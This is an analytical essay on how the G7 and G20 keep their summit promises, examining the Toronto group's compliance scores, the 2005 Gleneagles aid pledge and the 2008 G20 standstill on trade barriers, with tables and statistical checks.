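The average rose by three to five points between the interim and final reports every time, as expected when governments have more time to act. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave 92 full marks, 56 partial marks and 12 failures for action up to 28 December 2025. By the final report, 19 marks had risen by one step, 15 of them for France, Germany and Italy. Only the United States' mark on the Middle East had fallen, from +1 to −1.

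A member's score can also fall during the year. The American score for Apulia dropped from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in the final report, which covered action up to May 2025. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in January, and his administration became responsible for commitments it had not made.

The US score does not explain the fall in the average from 92% for Apulia to 80% for Kananaskis, however, because it slipped only from 75% to 73%. The average of the other seven members fell from 94% to 81%. Japan's score fell the most, from 90% to 65%, followed by those of France and Germany.

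A more serious possibility is that the fall reflects chance in which commitments were chosen. If the commitments were random samples, the standard error of the average score would be about four percentage points for the 20 Kananaskis commitments and just under three for Apulia's. The fall, about 11 points before rounding, is roughly 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. That would make chance an unlikely explanation, but the selectors do not choose at random, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

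A different mix of subjects could also lower the average without any government becoming less reliable. Both reports include similarly worded promises to strengthen border management, close digital divides and dismantle the criminal groups behind migrant smuggling. Together, these three promises scored 88% after Apulia and 94% after Kananaskis. Much of the weakness at Kananaskis was in subjects that the Apulia selection did not cover, such as wildfires, transnational repression, debt and the minerals roadmap.

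Three promises are too few to rule out a real decline, and the scores on regional security did fall. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that the drop from 96% to 80% in two years reflects a general collapse in follow-through. The 2020 and 2023 scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for later scores to rise.

### The G20 and an absent member

The G20's results are lower. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) scored 13 commitments from that summit and found average compliance of 70% (a score of +0.40) for action up to 5 November 2025. This is close to the G20's long-run average.

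The scorers checked different promises over different periods for Rio and Kananaskis, so the ten-point gap between the two summits is not a clean measure of how the G20 and G7 differ. The gap is also smaller than the one between Kananaskis and Apulia, both G7 summits. As with the G20's overall average, the score alone doesn't show how many promises were fully kept, and here the share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

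Under the Global Governance Program's rules, the period for judging the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 runs until the Miami summit begins. The scorers also presume that every member should comply with a collective promise. Even when a promise names only some countries, the others should support it or at least not get in the way. Applying this presumption to the United States, which boycotted the summit, is a new problem for the scorers.

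Including the United States would have a modest effect on the average. If the other 20 members score +0.40 and the United States scores −1 on everything, the average is (20 × 0.40 − 1) ÷ 21 = 0.33, or 67%, with the United States and 70% without it. Leaving it out seems fairer, since a government can't break a promise it didn't make, but the average would then not show whether the group can carry out its commitments when its largest economy doesn't take part.

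### Which way the rules push the score

Several of the scoring rules tend to raise the result. For example, scorers do not require proof that the summit caused an action, so the average rises when governments promise things they had already planned to do. The 80% score therefore overstates the summit's influence, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the marks.

The rule that gives full marks for earlier, unreversed action affects scores in the same direction. The Global Governance Program limits it mainly to yes-or-no matters, such as ratifying a treaty, where nothing remains to be done. Money from a multi-year budget announced shortly before the summit can also count, if the government is likely to spend a substantial part of it during the scoring period. These rules keep a country that acted early from scoring lower than one that waited for the summit, but they also give some countries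 full marks for decisions that the summit could not have influenced.

Governments also get 0 instead of −1 when their constitution prevents them from complying. Sometimes, as in Kokotsis's early scores, they also get 0 when a body outside the executive blocks them. This makes the average score higher than it would be if only results counted.

If analysts exhaust their sources and find nothing either way, the member usually gets −1. This rule gives governments a reason to publish what they do, but it scores a government that doesn't publicise its actions the same as one that does nothing. It also conflicts with the manual's own report template, which tells analysts to exclude members without available data from the average. Suppose that on one commitment six members score +1, one scores 0 and analysts find nothing on the eighth. The percentage score is 81% if the eighth gets −1 and 93% if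 analysts exclude it.

The effect of choosing promises that are easy to assess is less certain. Promises that governments can fulfil within a year are probably easier to keep than long-term ones, so favouring them should raise the average score. But favouring clear promises could lower it, because failure is harder to see when a promise is so vague that almost any activity can count towards it. Ease of assessment is only a secondary criterion, and the Kananaskis selection did include hard cases, such as halting deforestation by 2030.

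On balance, the rules probably make the scores too high as a measure of what summits achieve, but the scores could be either too high or too low as a measure of whether governments did what they promised.

The Global Governance Program suggests comparing summit promises with governments' domestic promises. It cites the Polimeter, a project at Laval University in Quebec, which found that four Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33% of their campaign pledges after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. The government elected in 2015 fulfilled 54% in its first year. The 66% full-compliance rate at Kananaskis is higher than either first-year figure. But parties design campaign pledges to take about four years, and many summit promises only commit governments to continue what they are doing, so the higher rate doesn't show that leaders are more faithful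 to each other than to voters.

### How much a disputed mark matters

The Toronto method is open to the objection that another team might give different marks on the same evidence. The Global Governance Program accepts that a three-point scale makes such judgements unavoidable, and that no single standard can always apply to every country, because members may take different actions to keep the same promise. Its safeguards are written guidelines, detailed notes on the evidence and an open invitation to challenge any mark. Readers can use these to check a result, but most will not work through hundreds of pages of notes.

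In a direct test, two analysts would separately mark the same members using the same guideline and evidence, then compare their marks. If both gave +1 two thirds of the time, they would agree fairly often even if they assigned the marks at random, so the test would have to measure how far their agreement exceeded chance.

The Programme also acknowledges that its selection of promises isn't random, but maintains that choosing systematically across subjects and documents gives a representative picture of the summit. That is a fair aim, but the selectors don't always achieve it. For example, digital promises were underrepresented in the Kananaskis selection. The Programme also grants that some promises take longer than a year and that countries pass budgets and laws on their own schedules. Giving work in progress a mark of 0 partly solves this problem, but a slow government that will eventually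 deliver gets the same mark as one that has stopped halfway.

Isolated errors matter much less for the summit average than for a single commitment. Moving one member's mark by one step changes that commitment's score by about six percentage points, that member's score by 2.5 points and the Kananaskis average by only 0.3. The difference between commitments that scored 81% and 88% is one step by one member, so it means little. The 30-point gap between the European Union and Japan would take 12 such steps to close.

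Averaging does not remove leniency that all the analysts share. If a stricter team had given a partial mark in 35 of the 106 cases that received full marks, the Kananaskis score would have fallen from 80% to 69%, and the full-compliance rate from 66% to 44%.

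## The 2005 Gleneagles promise to raise aid

The Toronto group scores each promise over a single year, from one summit to the next, but the G8 leaders who met at Gleneagles, Scotland, in July 2005 made a promise with a five-year deadline. They promised to give much more aid by 2010, especially to Africa. The OECD publishes aid statistics every year, so readers can compare the group's scores with the money donors actually gave.

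### A collective sum and national targets

Tony Blair, the British prime minister and summit host, had made aid to Africa a priority from the start of planning. In *Africa* (2005), the G8 leaders wrote that commitments by "the G8 and other donors" would raise aid to Africa by $25 billion a year by 2010, more than doubling the 2004 level. They also cited an OECD estimate that aid to all developing countries would rise by around $50 billion a year. Aid here means official development assistance, which includes government grants and cheap loans for development, as well as debt relief.

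Both sums therefore included money from countries that had no seat at the summit, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. Both were also forecasts of what separate pledges would add up to. At the final press conference, the forecast for Africa became a promise: "We have agreed to double aid for Africa by 2010." The Toronto group, then called the G8 Research Group, chose to score that version in *Official Development Assistance* (2006).

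The leaders also attached a list of each member's own targets, and the table compares the main ones with the results. The Hindu gives British aid as a share of national income for 2010, *Falling Short of Aid Targets* (Bellemare, 2011) gives the German and Italian shares, and Left Foot Forward (2010) gives the Japanese shortfall. The EU total comes from the European Commission's *Commissioner Piebalgs calls for EU to maintain its leadership* (2011). The other results come from two G8 Research Group assessments, both titled *Africa*, for 2007–08 and 2008–09.

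| Member | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Double direct spending in Africa by 2007/08; total aid of 0.7% of national income by 2013 | Met the Africa target; total aid at 0.56% in 2010 |
| Germany | 0.51% of national income in 2010 | 0.38% |
| Italy | 0.51% of national income in 2010 | 0.15% |
| France | 0.5% of national income in 2007 | 0.39% |
| European Union and its members | From €34.5 billion in 2004 to €67 billion in 2010 | €53.8 billion |
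| United States | Double aid to sub-Saharan Africa, 2004–2010 | $7.6 billion in 2008, against a goal of $8.7 billion for 2010 |
| Canada | Double aid to Africa by 2008/09 | Met, according to the government |
| Japan | $10 billion more in total over five years; double aid to Africa in three | About $4 billion short of the total; met the Africa target |
| Russia | Cancel $11.3 billion of African debt; no target for aid | Cancelled the debts of the heavily indebted poor countries |

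In 2010 the United States gave 0.21% of its national income as aid, a much smaller share than Germany, but it had promised less. Devex, a development news service, reported in February 2010 that the OECD expected the United States to meet its target.

Whether Canada kept its promise depends on the starting point. The government doubled the C$1.05 billion that Canada had actually spent in 2003/04 and declared the promise kept at C$2.1 billion. Paul Martin, who had made the promise as prime minister, argued that the starting point was C$1.4 billion and the target C$2.8 billion.

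### What donors gave in 2010

Aid was $78.7 billion in 2004, according to the OECD's *Development Assistance Increasing* (2005). Statistics Norway's *Development aid at historic high in 2010* (2011) puts the 2010 total at $128.7 billion, the highest on record. The difference is $50 billion, so the donors appear to have met their promise exactly.

Donors had not met the target, because the promised $50 billion was in 2004 dollars. By 2010, inflation and exchange-rate changes had raised the number of dollars needed to deliver the same aid. The United Nations' *Where are the gaps?* (2011) converts the target to $148.5 billion in 2010 dollars, against $127.6 billion delivered (excluding South Korea, a new member of the donor group). For Africa, the target was $64 billion and donors gave $46 billion. The communiqué did not state which year's dollars it meant, which left room for a calculation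 that favored donors by ignoring these changes.

The OECD estimated, according to Devex's *Donors missed 2010 aid targets*, that aid had risen by $30 billion, at least $19 billion less than promised. Africa had received $11 billion of the extra $25 billion it was promised. Donors thus delivered about 61% of the total promised increase and 44% of the increase for Africa. They reached 86% of the target level for total aid and 72% of the target level for Africa, but those figures include money they were already giving in 2004.

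Several targets were shares of national income, so the amount a donor owed also depended on its economy. A country with an income of €2 trillion and a target of 0.5% owes €10 billion. If a recession reduces its income by 5%, it can keep its promise in full by giving €9.5 billion. In February 2010 the OECD attributed $4 billion of an expected $21 billion gap to weak growth, according to KFF, an American health-policy organisation. A year later the OECD attributed only a little over $1 billion to lower national income and the other $18 billion to donors who had not met their commitments.

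This calculation covers only the automatic effect of a smaller economy. The financial crisis also left governments with large deficits and made aid harder to defend at home, so it probably explains more than $1 billion of the gap. The crisis does not explain why France had already missed its target in 2007.

### The marks for the aid promise

Dobson (2026), in *G7 performance on development*, gives an average of 85% for the development commitments made in 2005. The aid promise itself did much worse. Its compliance score was +0.22, or 61%, the third-lowest of the 21 commitments in the G8 Research Group's *Final Compliance Report* (2006). Debt relief for Africa, from the same summit, scored 100%. (That report prints the aid score as "22%", because it used a scale from −100% to +100%.)

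The leaders repeated the promise at later summits, and the group scored it again. The last column comes from the *2009 L'Aquila G8 Summit Final Compliance Report* (Davidson, Logarajah and colleagues, 2010).

| Member | 2005–06 | 2007–08 | 2008–09 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Italy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
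| Japan | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Russia | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| United States | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Compliance score | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Percentage score | 61% | 72% | 72% | 67% |

(For 2008–09 the group's own table gives the European Union −1, but its text and its average use 0.)

Some of the marks matched the eventual results well. Italy never scored above 0, and Britain and Canada got full marks every time. The clearest error was in the marks for Germany, which got full marks three times in a row although its aid reached only 0.38% instead of 0.51%. Russia first got −1 for not moving towards doubling its aid, which it had never promised to do, and then +1 mainly for cancelling debts.

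The first score, 61%, matches the share of the promised increase that donors delivered, but this is a coincidence because the score is an average of marks.

### How a donor can pass every year and miss the target

In 2008–09, a member earned full marks (+1) if its total aid grew by more than 5% after inflation. Aid growing at 5% a year would not double in six years. The Global Governance Program's manual gives the example of a $1 billion budget that must double in that time. The table shows recalculated figures for this example and adds a donor whose aid grows by 5% a year, roughly the minimum for +1 under the 2008–09 rule. All sums are in billions of dollars, adjusted for inflation.

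| Year | Even steps | Steady growth of 12.2% | Growth of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 |

With even steps, the budget rises each year by one sixth of the original sum, or 16.7%. With steady growth, it rises each year by 12.2% of the previous year's budget, the rate r that satisfies (1 + r)⁶ = 2. The manual gives 18% and 12.5%, which are slightly too high. The donor growing at 5% could pass every year and finish with an increase of 34% instead of 100%.

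Because each year is scored separately, an earlier shortfall also does not raise the next year's requirement. After three years of 5% growth, this donor would need to increase its budget by 20% a year to double it on time, but the 2008–09 rule would still require only 5%.

For promises of money, the Global Governance Program rejects equal yearly increases, arguing that governments tend to raise budgets by percentages and that inflation erodes fixed sums. It recommends growth of about 12.5% a year for a doubling, with allowance for donors that made large increases earlier. For other promises, such as halving deaths from tuberculosis by 2010, it recommends dividing the work equally between the years. The choice of path can change a donor's mark. In year 3, a donor giving $1.45 billion would be ahead of the steady-growth path but behind the equal-increase path. It is also not obvious why progress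 against a disease should be more even than growth in a budget.

The manual's final test is looser than either path. A government must have made progress and still be able to feasibly reach the goal, but its increases can be irregular or come as a lump sum. A government could therefore defend a long delay by pointing to a large increase planned for the last year.

Some marks were generous for other reasons. Canada got +1 for 2007–08 even though its aid to Africa fell 9% in 2007, because the analyst gave weight to announcements of more money for 2008. Germany got +1 for 2008–09 for a substantial increase, although the analyst noted that the anti-poverty group ONE considered the country off track for 2010.

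The final result also came too late to count in the scores. The period for the 2009 promise ended in June 2010, more than nine months before the OECD published the aid totals for 2010. At the 2010 summit in Muskoka, Canada, the leaders reaffirmed their "commitments, including on ODA", without giving a sum or a date. The G8 Research Group's *Official Development Assistance* (2011), an interim assessment from that February, gave this vaguer promise a score of 83%. Less than two months later, the OECD announced that donors had missed the Gleneagles target by $19 billion.

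### The G8's own accounts

In June 2010 the G8 governments published a review of their own record, the *Muskoka Accountability Report* (2010). It covered 56 development commitments, most of them made since Gleneagles. They conceded that in some areas the G8 "has further to go to fully deliver on its promises", and reported that they were about four-fifths of the way to the $50 billion increase, according to Devex.

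The OECD had forecast four months earlier that donors would deliver only $27 billion of a promised $48 billion, or 56%. The G8 report generally counted in current dollars, which probably explains most of the difference. *Taking Stock of Accountability at the 2010 G8 Muskoka Summit* (Bracht, 2010) pointed out that the report also did not score individual commitments or countries. Readers therefore had no scores showing which governments had caused the shortfall.

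In 2011 the leaders admitted that they had not met all their commitments in full and said they would "strive to maintain our efforts". They also noted that G8 aid had risen 8.1%, from $82.55 billion in 2009 to $89.25 billion in 2010. The Global Governance Program interprets "maintain our efforts" as a promise by each member to raise aid by another 8.1%. This is a demanding interpretation, because the phrase could just as easily mean keeping aid at the same level.

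The G7 has since received high compliance scores for its development promises, including 100% for the 2023 summit and 88% for 2024. But Dobson attributes high compliance on development to cheap actions directly within leaders' control, so these scores are not evidence that aid budgets have grown.

### Did the promise raise aid anyway?

A government can miss an ambitious aid target and still give more than it would have given without one. ONE made this case in *G8's Africa pledge delivered 'historic results' for world's poorest, DATA Report says* (2010). It expected the G7 countries to deliver 61% of their pledge to sub-Saharan Africa by the end of that year, and called the increase historic. Germany missed its target badly, but figures from the Muskoka report, published by Global Policy Forum (2010), show that it raised its total aid by 59% between 2004 and 2009.

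Some governments also used the promise as a working target. In 2009 Timothy Geithner, the American treasury secretary, reported progress towards the Gleneagles goal in dollars. British aid rose by almost 20% in 2010, during a fiscal crisis. Italy, however, cut its foreign ministry's aid by 56% in its 2009 budget.

But aid was already rising before Gleneagles, by about 20% after inflation between 2000 and 2004. At that pace, it would have risen by about $25 billion by 2010, compared with the actual increase of $30 billion. By this rough comparison, the promise added $5 billion a year, a tenth of the amount promised. The true effect could be larger, because without the promise the financial crisis might have stopped the growth.

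An estimate from the time of the summit also suggests that Gleneagles could only have raised aid by much less than $50 billion. Oxfam (2005) calculated that the G8's pledges of the previous year would add $16 billion to annual aid by 2010, out of an expected increase of $48 billion. The other $32 billion would have to come from earlier plans and other donors. The actual increase was slightly less than that, at $30 billion. The new pledges may still have had an effect, since donors might have fallen short of their earlier plans as well. Gleneagles plausibly raised aid, especially from Britain and the United States, but most of the $30 billion would probably have come without it.

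## The G20's 2008 promise not to raise trade barriers

At their Washington summit in November 2008, as the financial crisis spread, the G20 leaders promised not to raise "new barriers to investment or to trade in goods and services" for twelve months. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) also ruled out new export restrictions, and any measures to stimulate exports that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Trade diplomats call this kind of promise a standstill.

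Only the last part of the promise refers to WTO rules, so read literally, a new import barrier is a breach even if the WTO permits it. The WTO permits many such barriers. A government can put an anti-dumping duty on goods that foreign firms export at unfairly low prices, or a temporary safeguard on a product whose imports have surged. It can also raise an ordinary tariff up to a ceiling agreed with other members, and many developing countries have ceilings well above their actual tariffs.

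### Eight versions of one promise

G20 leaders repeatedly renewed their promise not to raise trade barriers. The table uses the G20 Research Group's *G20 Summit Compliance Data Set* (2015), and the full-compliance rates come from the individual marks in that data set.

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Compliance score | Percentage score | Full-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, November 2008 | Standstill for twelve months | +0.59 | 79% | 59% |
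| London, April 2009 | Extension to the end of 2010 | +0.50 | 75% | 55% |
| Pittsburgh, September 2009 | Reaffirmation | +0.05 | 53% | 30% |
| Toronto, June 2010 | Extension to the end of 2013 | +0.15 | 58% | 55% |
| Seoul, November 2010 | Reaffirmation | −0.05 | 48% | 20% |
| Cannes, November 2011 | Reaffirmation, and removal of new barriers | +0.25 | 63% | 45% |
| Los Cabos, June 2012 | Extension to the end of 2014 | +0.25 | 63% | 50% |
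| St Petersburg, September 2013 | Extension to the end of 2016 | −0.35 | 33% | 10% |

Across the eight summits, 63 of the 157 marks are +1, a full-compliance rate of 40%.

At London the leaders also promised to notify the WTO of any new barriers and to "rectify promptly any such measures", even though they were promising not to raise any. A column on VoxEU, a website for economists' commentary, defended the combination as normal trade diplomacy, in which diplomats assume that governments will protect some industries whatever they promise, and try to limit the damage.

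### What counts as a breach

The Toronto group scored the Washington promise jointly with a team at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. In *G20 Commitment on "Rejecting Protectionism" Compliance Performance Report*, Larionova, Kirton and colleagues (2009) gave 10 of 17 members full marks and the other seven partial marks. They covered only the first four months of the twelve-month promise. They acknowledged that two of its three parts don't mention the WTO, but they judged all three by WTO rules, on the principle of "not guilty until proved otherwise". Argentina had introduced discretionary import licences for about 1,200 consumer goods, which made up half of its consumer-goods imports by value. The scorers treated the licences as Argentina's legitimate right, but marked it down for subsidising exporters.

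The official monitors list governments' trade measures without grading them. The *Report on G20 Trade and Investment Measures* (2009), by the WTO, the OECD and UNCTAD (the United Nations trade and development body), covers April to August 2009 and includes a disclaimer that listing a measure implies no judgement about whether it is protectionist. The organisations collected the information from governments and public sources, then sent it to each government for checking. Twelve members notified their own measures, six notified nothing, and Japan and the United States reported only what other members had done. Cooperation had improved by 2013, when every delegation supplied information and all but South Africa answered the final request for verification, according to the WTO (2013).

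The three organisations found "policy slippage" in 2009, including higher tariffs, new import licences and the return of dairy export subsidies in the European Union and the United States. But they saw no widespread use of trade restrictions. G20 members opened 86 anti-dumping investigations in the first seven months of 2009, down from 93 a year earlier. Safeguard investigations rose from 2 to 16, but India opened 14 of those. New restrictions increased after the first recovery. Insurance Journal's *ICC Denounces Growing Protectionist Trend in G20 Countries* (2011) quotes the official finding that members had introduced more new restrictions between October 2010 and April 2011 than in any earlier reporting period, including 30 on exports.

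Some governments disliked even this mild supervision. According to Global Issues' *TRADE* (2009), several WTO members argued that WTO staff had no mandate to monitor protectionism. Others complained that the reports listed small countries' measures however little trade they affected, but barely covered American and European rescues of banks and carmakers.

Those rescues are central to the third record, Global Trade Alert, an independent database launched in June 2009. It counts any government measure that discriminates against foreign commercial interests, including those of investors, workers and owners of intellectual property. Evenett (2009), in *Crisis-era protectionism one year after the Washington G20 meeting*, reported that G20 governments had taken 179 harmful measures in the year after the promise, about one every other day. Worldwide, bailouts and other financial aid made up a third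 of harmful measures, and most of these packages went to industries outside finance. Anti-dumping duties, safeguards and similar defences made up another fifth, while tariff increases made up only a seventh.

Slightly over half of the measures that Global Trade Alert counted as harmful were therefore of kinds that the first Toronto–Moscow report would mostly have excused. The difference in verdicts comes largely from rules like these:

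| Record | Subsidy to a domestic carmaker | Anti-dumping duty |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto–Moscow, for Washington 2008 | No breach without a WTO ruling | No breach without a WTO ruling |
| Toronto–Moscow, for St Petersburg 2013 | Breach | Breach |
| WTO, OECD and UNCTAD | Reported without a verdict | Reported without a verdict |
| Global Trade Alert | Harmful if it discriminates | Harmful |

On import barriers, Evenett's reading is closer to the text, since the leaders made no exception for duties that the WTO allows. Bailouts are harder to classify. A subsidy to a domestic factory hurts foreign competitors, but many people would not call it a new barrier to trade. Evenett himself pointed out that subsidies may have sustained trade while making countries poorer, by keeping open factories that would otherwise have closed.

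The economist Patrick Messerlin objected that zero was too strict a benchmark, because governments always change some tariffs. He suggested treating changes as routine if they affected no more than about 4% of tariff lines, the product categories in a customs schedule. Evenett replied that at least 14 countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan, had passed that mark with discriminatory measures alone.

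Global Trade Alert also revises its figures upward after publication. By 2012 it had added 226 measures to its original count for 2010 and 2011, an increase of 36%, according to GlobalCapital's *G20 accused of hypocrisy over trade pledge*. The most recent year will therefore tend to look better than it was.

### Same words, different marks

The G8 leaders made the same promise in July 2009 at L'Aquila, Italy, in nearly identical words. This time the Toronto group counted each member's new barriers, giving a 0 for one and a −1 for two. The G8 Research Group's *2009 Interim Compliance Report* (2010) gave eight of the nine members −1 and only Japan +1. These marks average −0.78, or 11% as a percentage score, though the report prints the average as +0.67. The same nine members had scored 83% on the Washington promise.

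Italy, Britain and the European Union failed on the L'Aquila promise but got full marks for the Pittsburgh one, made two months later. Japan's results were the reverse. Governments may have behaved worse in the second half of 2009, but not by enough to explain these differences.

For the St Petersburg summit, the scorers tried a relative test. *2013 St. Petersburg G20 Summit Final Compliance Report* (Bocknek, Gavrilova and colleagues, 2014) gave +1 only to members with no new measures, 0 to those at or below the group's median of five, and −1 to those above it. Canada got 0 with five measures, and Argentina got −1 with six, including reference prices for imported microphones and inflatable swimming pools.

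Under a test like this, each government's mark depends on what the others do. In the *2013 St. Petersburg G20 Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2014) by Bocknek, Gavrilova and colleagues, the median was one measure, and South Africa failed with two. By the final report South Africa had four measures, but the median had risen to five, so its mark improved to 0. Between the two reports, the count rose from 0 to 13 for France and from 0 to 14 for Britain, close to the European Union's 13. The analysts had probably started counting EU trade measures against each member state as well. If so, a single EU trade measure could lower the EU's mark and those of its four member states in the G20.

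The average for St Petersburg fell from 53% in the interim report to 33% in the final one. For Seoul it fell from 63% in the G20 Research Group's *2010 Seoul G20 Interim Compliance Report* (2011) to 48% in the later data set. Summit averages usually rise between the two reports, as they did after Kananaskis, but members have more chances to break a ban as time passes.

This may also explain why *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation* (2012), from HSE in Moscow, gives the standstill only −0.35, or 33%, although most of the separate summit scores up to then were positive. Larionova (2012), who led that work, judged members on everything they had done between the adoption of a decision and October 2012, instead of starting afresh after each summit.

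### Did the promise restrain anyone?

Evenett called the pledges "useless" in 2012, noting that G20 members accounted for almost 80% of the world's protectionist measures. That share proves little, because the members also produce about 85% of the world's output. A 2013 VoxEU column on Global Trade Alert's data made a better comparison, finding that G20 members had a worse record than mid-sized trading nations that had made no such promise. By August of that year, the members had taken 1,527 harmful measures since the Washington summit. This comparison is imperfect too, because Evenett had found that countries with larger economies and more imports tend to take more measures anyway.

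Defenders of the promise point to the 1930s, when countries answered each other's tariffs with more tariffs. Nothing on that scale happened in 2009, although world trade was shrinking fast. Evenett agreed, noting that new discrimination affected a quarter or more of tariff lines in only four countries. But he argued that protectionism can do plenty of harm without matching the 1930s.

The VoxEU column on the London summit argued that the Washington promise had "worked" despite its many breaches, because it reminded exporters that protection at home would invite protection abroad. According to the column, ministers who opposed a new barrier could also begin their case by citing the national leader's promise not to raise any. Brazil may be an example. In January 2009 its government announced import controls covering 60% of imports, then quickly dropped them. Larionova and colleagues report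 that President Lula da Silva did not want the country to be labelled protectionist. The G20 promise may have made that label more embarrassing, though Brazil's importers had their own reasons to object to the controls.

Governments also had other reasons not to raise trade barriers. WTO law bound most of them, and in 2009 the WTO, OECD and UNCTAD gave international rules much of the credit. Manufacturers that relied on imported parts stood to lose from tariffs. Governments could also help troubled industries with cheap loans and bailouts, which made tariffs less necessary. The three organisations found that the number of new measures was in line with earlier downturns. There was no G20 standstill in those downturns, so the promise may have added nothing. But the 2009 slump was exceptionally deep, so an ordinary amount of protection could also mean that governments held back.

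The timing of protectionist measures supports the sceptics. A later VoxEU column described a surge of protectionism in 2008 and 2009, a lull as growth recovered in 2010 and 2011, and then an acceleration as growth slowed. The promise was in force throughout, so the economy explains these swings better than the promise does. Evenett (2011) was not confident that the WTO could restrain protectionism either, and concluded that open trade would have to depend on "other incentives". The promise may well have prevented a few measures in the first months, when leaders were frightened and watching each other closely, but there is little sign that the later renewals had much effect.

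### How the promise lapsed

At Hangzhou, China, in 2016, the leaders extended the standstill for the last time, to the end of 2018. They weakened the text at Hamburg the following year, after Donald Trump had taken office. They still promised to fight protectionism, but also recognised a role for "legitimate trade defence instruments". In March 2018, with the standstill still formally in force, the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. At Buenos Aires that November, the only important trade issue the leaders could agree on was WTO reform, according to the 2019 edition of Marchyshyn's *G20 Performance on Trade*, and they let the promise expire.

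Later texts are much softer. At New Delhi in 2023, the leaders spoke of "discouraging protectionism", which lets each government decide what that requires. Official monitoring continued after the promise ended. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20's 2024 host, cites a December 2023 WTO notice that members' trade policies were becoming more restrictive.

In April 2025 the United States imposed a 10% tariff on most imports, and in August it raised the rate for many countries. The G20's Washington standstill was no longer in force by then. If it had been, these tariffs would have been its clearest breach. The G7 has not made a similar promise. The only trade promise from Kananaskis that the Toronto group scored concerned critical minerals, and *G7 France* describes a lack of international solidarity on export controls and other trade restrictions.

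The 2025 tariffs also show a weakness in counting the number of trade measures. Under the St Petersburg rules, a single tariff on nearly all imports would count as one measure, the same as Brazil's anti-dumping duty on PVC resin. A government that imposed only that tariff could score 0, while one that imposed six minor duties failed. The WTO avoids this problem by calculating the share of imports that new restrictions cover, though this method misses subsidies.

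### One breach is enough

At Pittsburgh the leaders made two promises about open trade. The standstill, a promise not to raise trade barriers, scored 53%. The other, to "support open trade and investment" while "actively rejecting protectionist measures", scored 85%. India, Japan and Russia got full marks on the second promise but −1 on the standstill because they had raised barriers.

These marks may be correct. A government can meet a promise to support something with one trade agreement or one programme, but a single new duty breaks a promise to refrain. Suppose a government makes 100 trade decisions a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of creating a new barrier. Its chance of avoiding a breach all year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each decision instead has an independent 1% chance of opening a market, and one such act is enough to count as support, its chance of meeting a promise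 to support is 63%. Over two years the first figure falls to 13% and the second rises to 87%.

Some bans score well. At Cannes the leaders agreed to remove export restrictions on food that the World Food Programme, the United Nations food-aid agency, buys for humanitarian purposes, and not to impose new ones. That promise scored 98%, and only China received less than full marks. It covered one buyer and one purpose, so governments had few occasions to break it and little to gain from it. The Washington promise covered all goods, services and investment during the worst recession in decades, when almost every industry had a reason to ask for help.

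## How follow-through differs by subject

The G20's promise not to raise trade barriers scored poorly, perhaps because governments find all trade promises hard to keep or because this one was too broad. Comparing it with other trade promises, and trade with other subjects, helps decide between these explanations.

The table gives percentage scores, with the number of scored commitments in brackets. The G20 figures are Kirton's and cover commitments made from 2008 to 2024. Their average for all subjects includes some that the table omits, such as taxation. The G7 figures come from articles that the Toronto group's researchers wrote for *G7 France*, each on a single subject. Most of these averages start between 1975 and 2001 and run to the 2024 summit. Macroeconomic policy means budgets, interest rates and other policies that affect the whole economy.

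| Subject | G20 | G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic policy | 81% (40) | 85% (34) |
| Financial regulation | 76% (24) | – |
| Labour and employment | 76% (30) | – |
| Digital economy | 75% (19) | 74% (22) |
| Energy | 71% (28) | 85% (33) |
| Climate change | 70% (55) | 74% (103) |
| Health | 70% (32) | 76% (106) |
| Reform of international financial institutions | 69% (11) | 78% (1) |
| Development | 68% (61) | 77% (62) |
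| Trade | 67% (30) | 70% (55) |
| Gender equality | 65% (19) | 74% (53) |
| Crime and corruption | 60% (16) | – |
| Regional security | 48% (1) | 83% (19), Ukraine only |
| All subjects | 71% (447) | 78% |

### Small samples and conflicting figures

The G20's 48% for regional security comes from a single promise, made in Rio in 2024, on humanitarian aid and the protection of civilians in Gaza and Lebanon. Wu and Kaur gave 16 of the 21 members a 0 for it. The G7 has a much longer record on security. *G7/8 Compliance Averages by Issue* (Bracht and Nguyen 2018) lists 30 security promises with an average of 81%.

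Some of the published figures conflict. *G7 performance on digitalisation* (Scott, 2026) gives an average of 74%, but its lowest annual scores are 72% and 75%, and three other years scored 94% or more. These figures are compatible only if a large share of the 22 promises came from the lowest-scoring years. The members' scores in the same article average 77%. On financial regulation, an article from the Global Solutions Initiative, a network of think tanks, reports scores of 86% for G20 promises that refer to international law and 79% for those that don't. Its overall average must therefore be higher than the 76% in the table, perhaps because it covers a different set of promises.

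Some of the differences in the table could also be due to chance. The scores of the 13 Rio promises have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If that is typical, the average of 30 promises has a standard error of about three points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about four. The 14-point gap between macroeconomic policy and trade is therefore probably not due to chance. But climate, development, trade and gender equality are all within five points of each other, so their order could easily be.

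This calculation assumes the promises are independent, but the trade promises are not. The eight versions of the standstill averaged 59%. If all eight are among the 30 trade promises, the other 22 averaged about 70%, almost the same as the average for all subjects. Most of the G20's apparent weakness on trade therefore comes from one promise that the leaders kept renewing.

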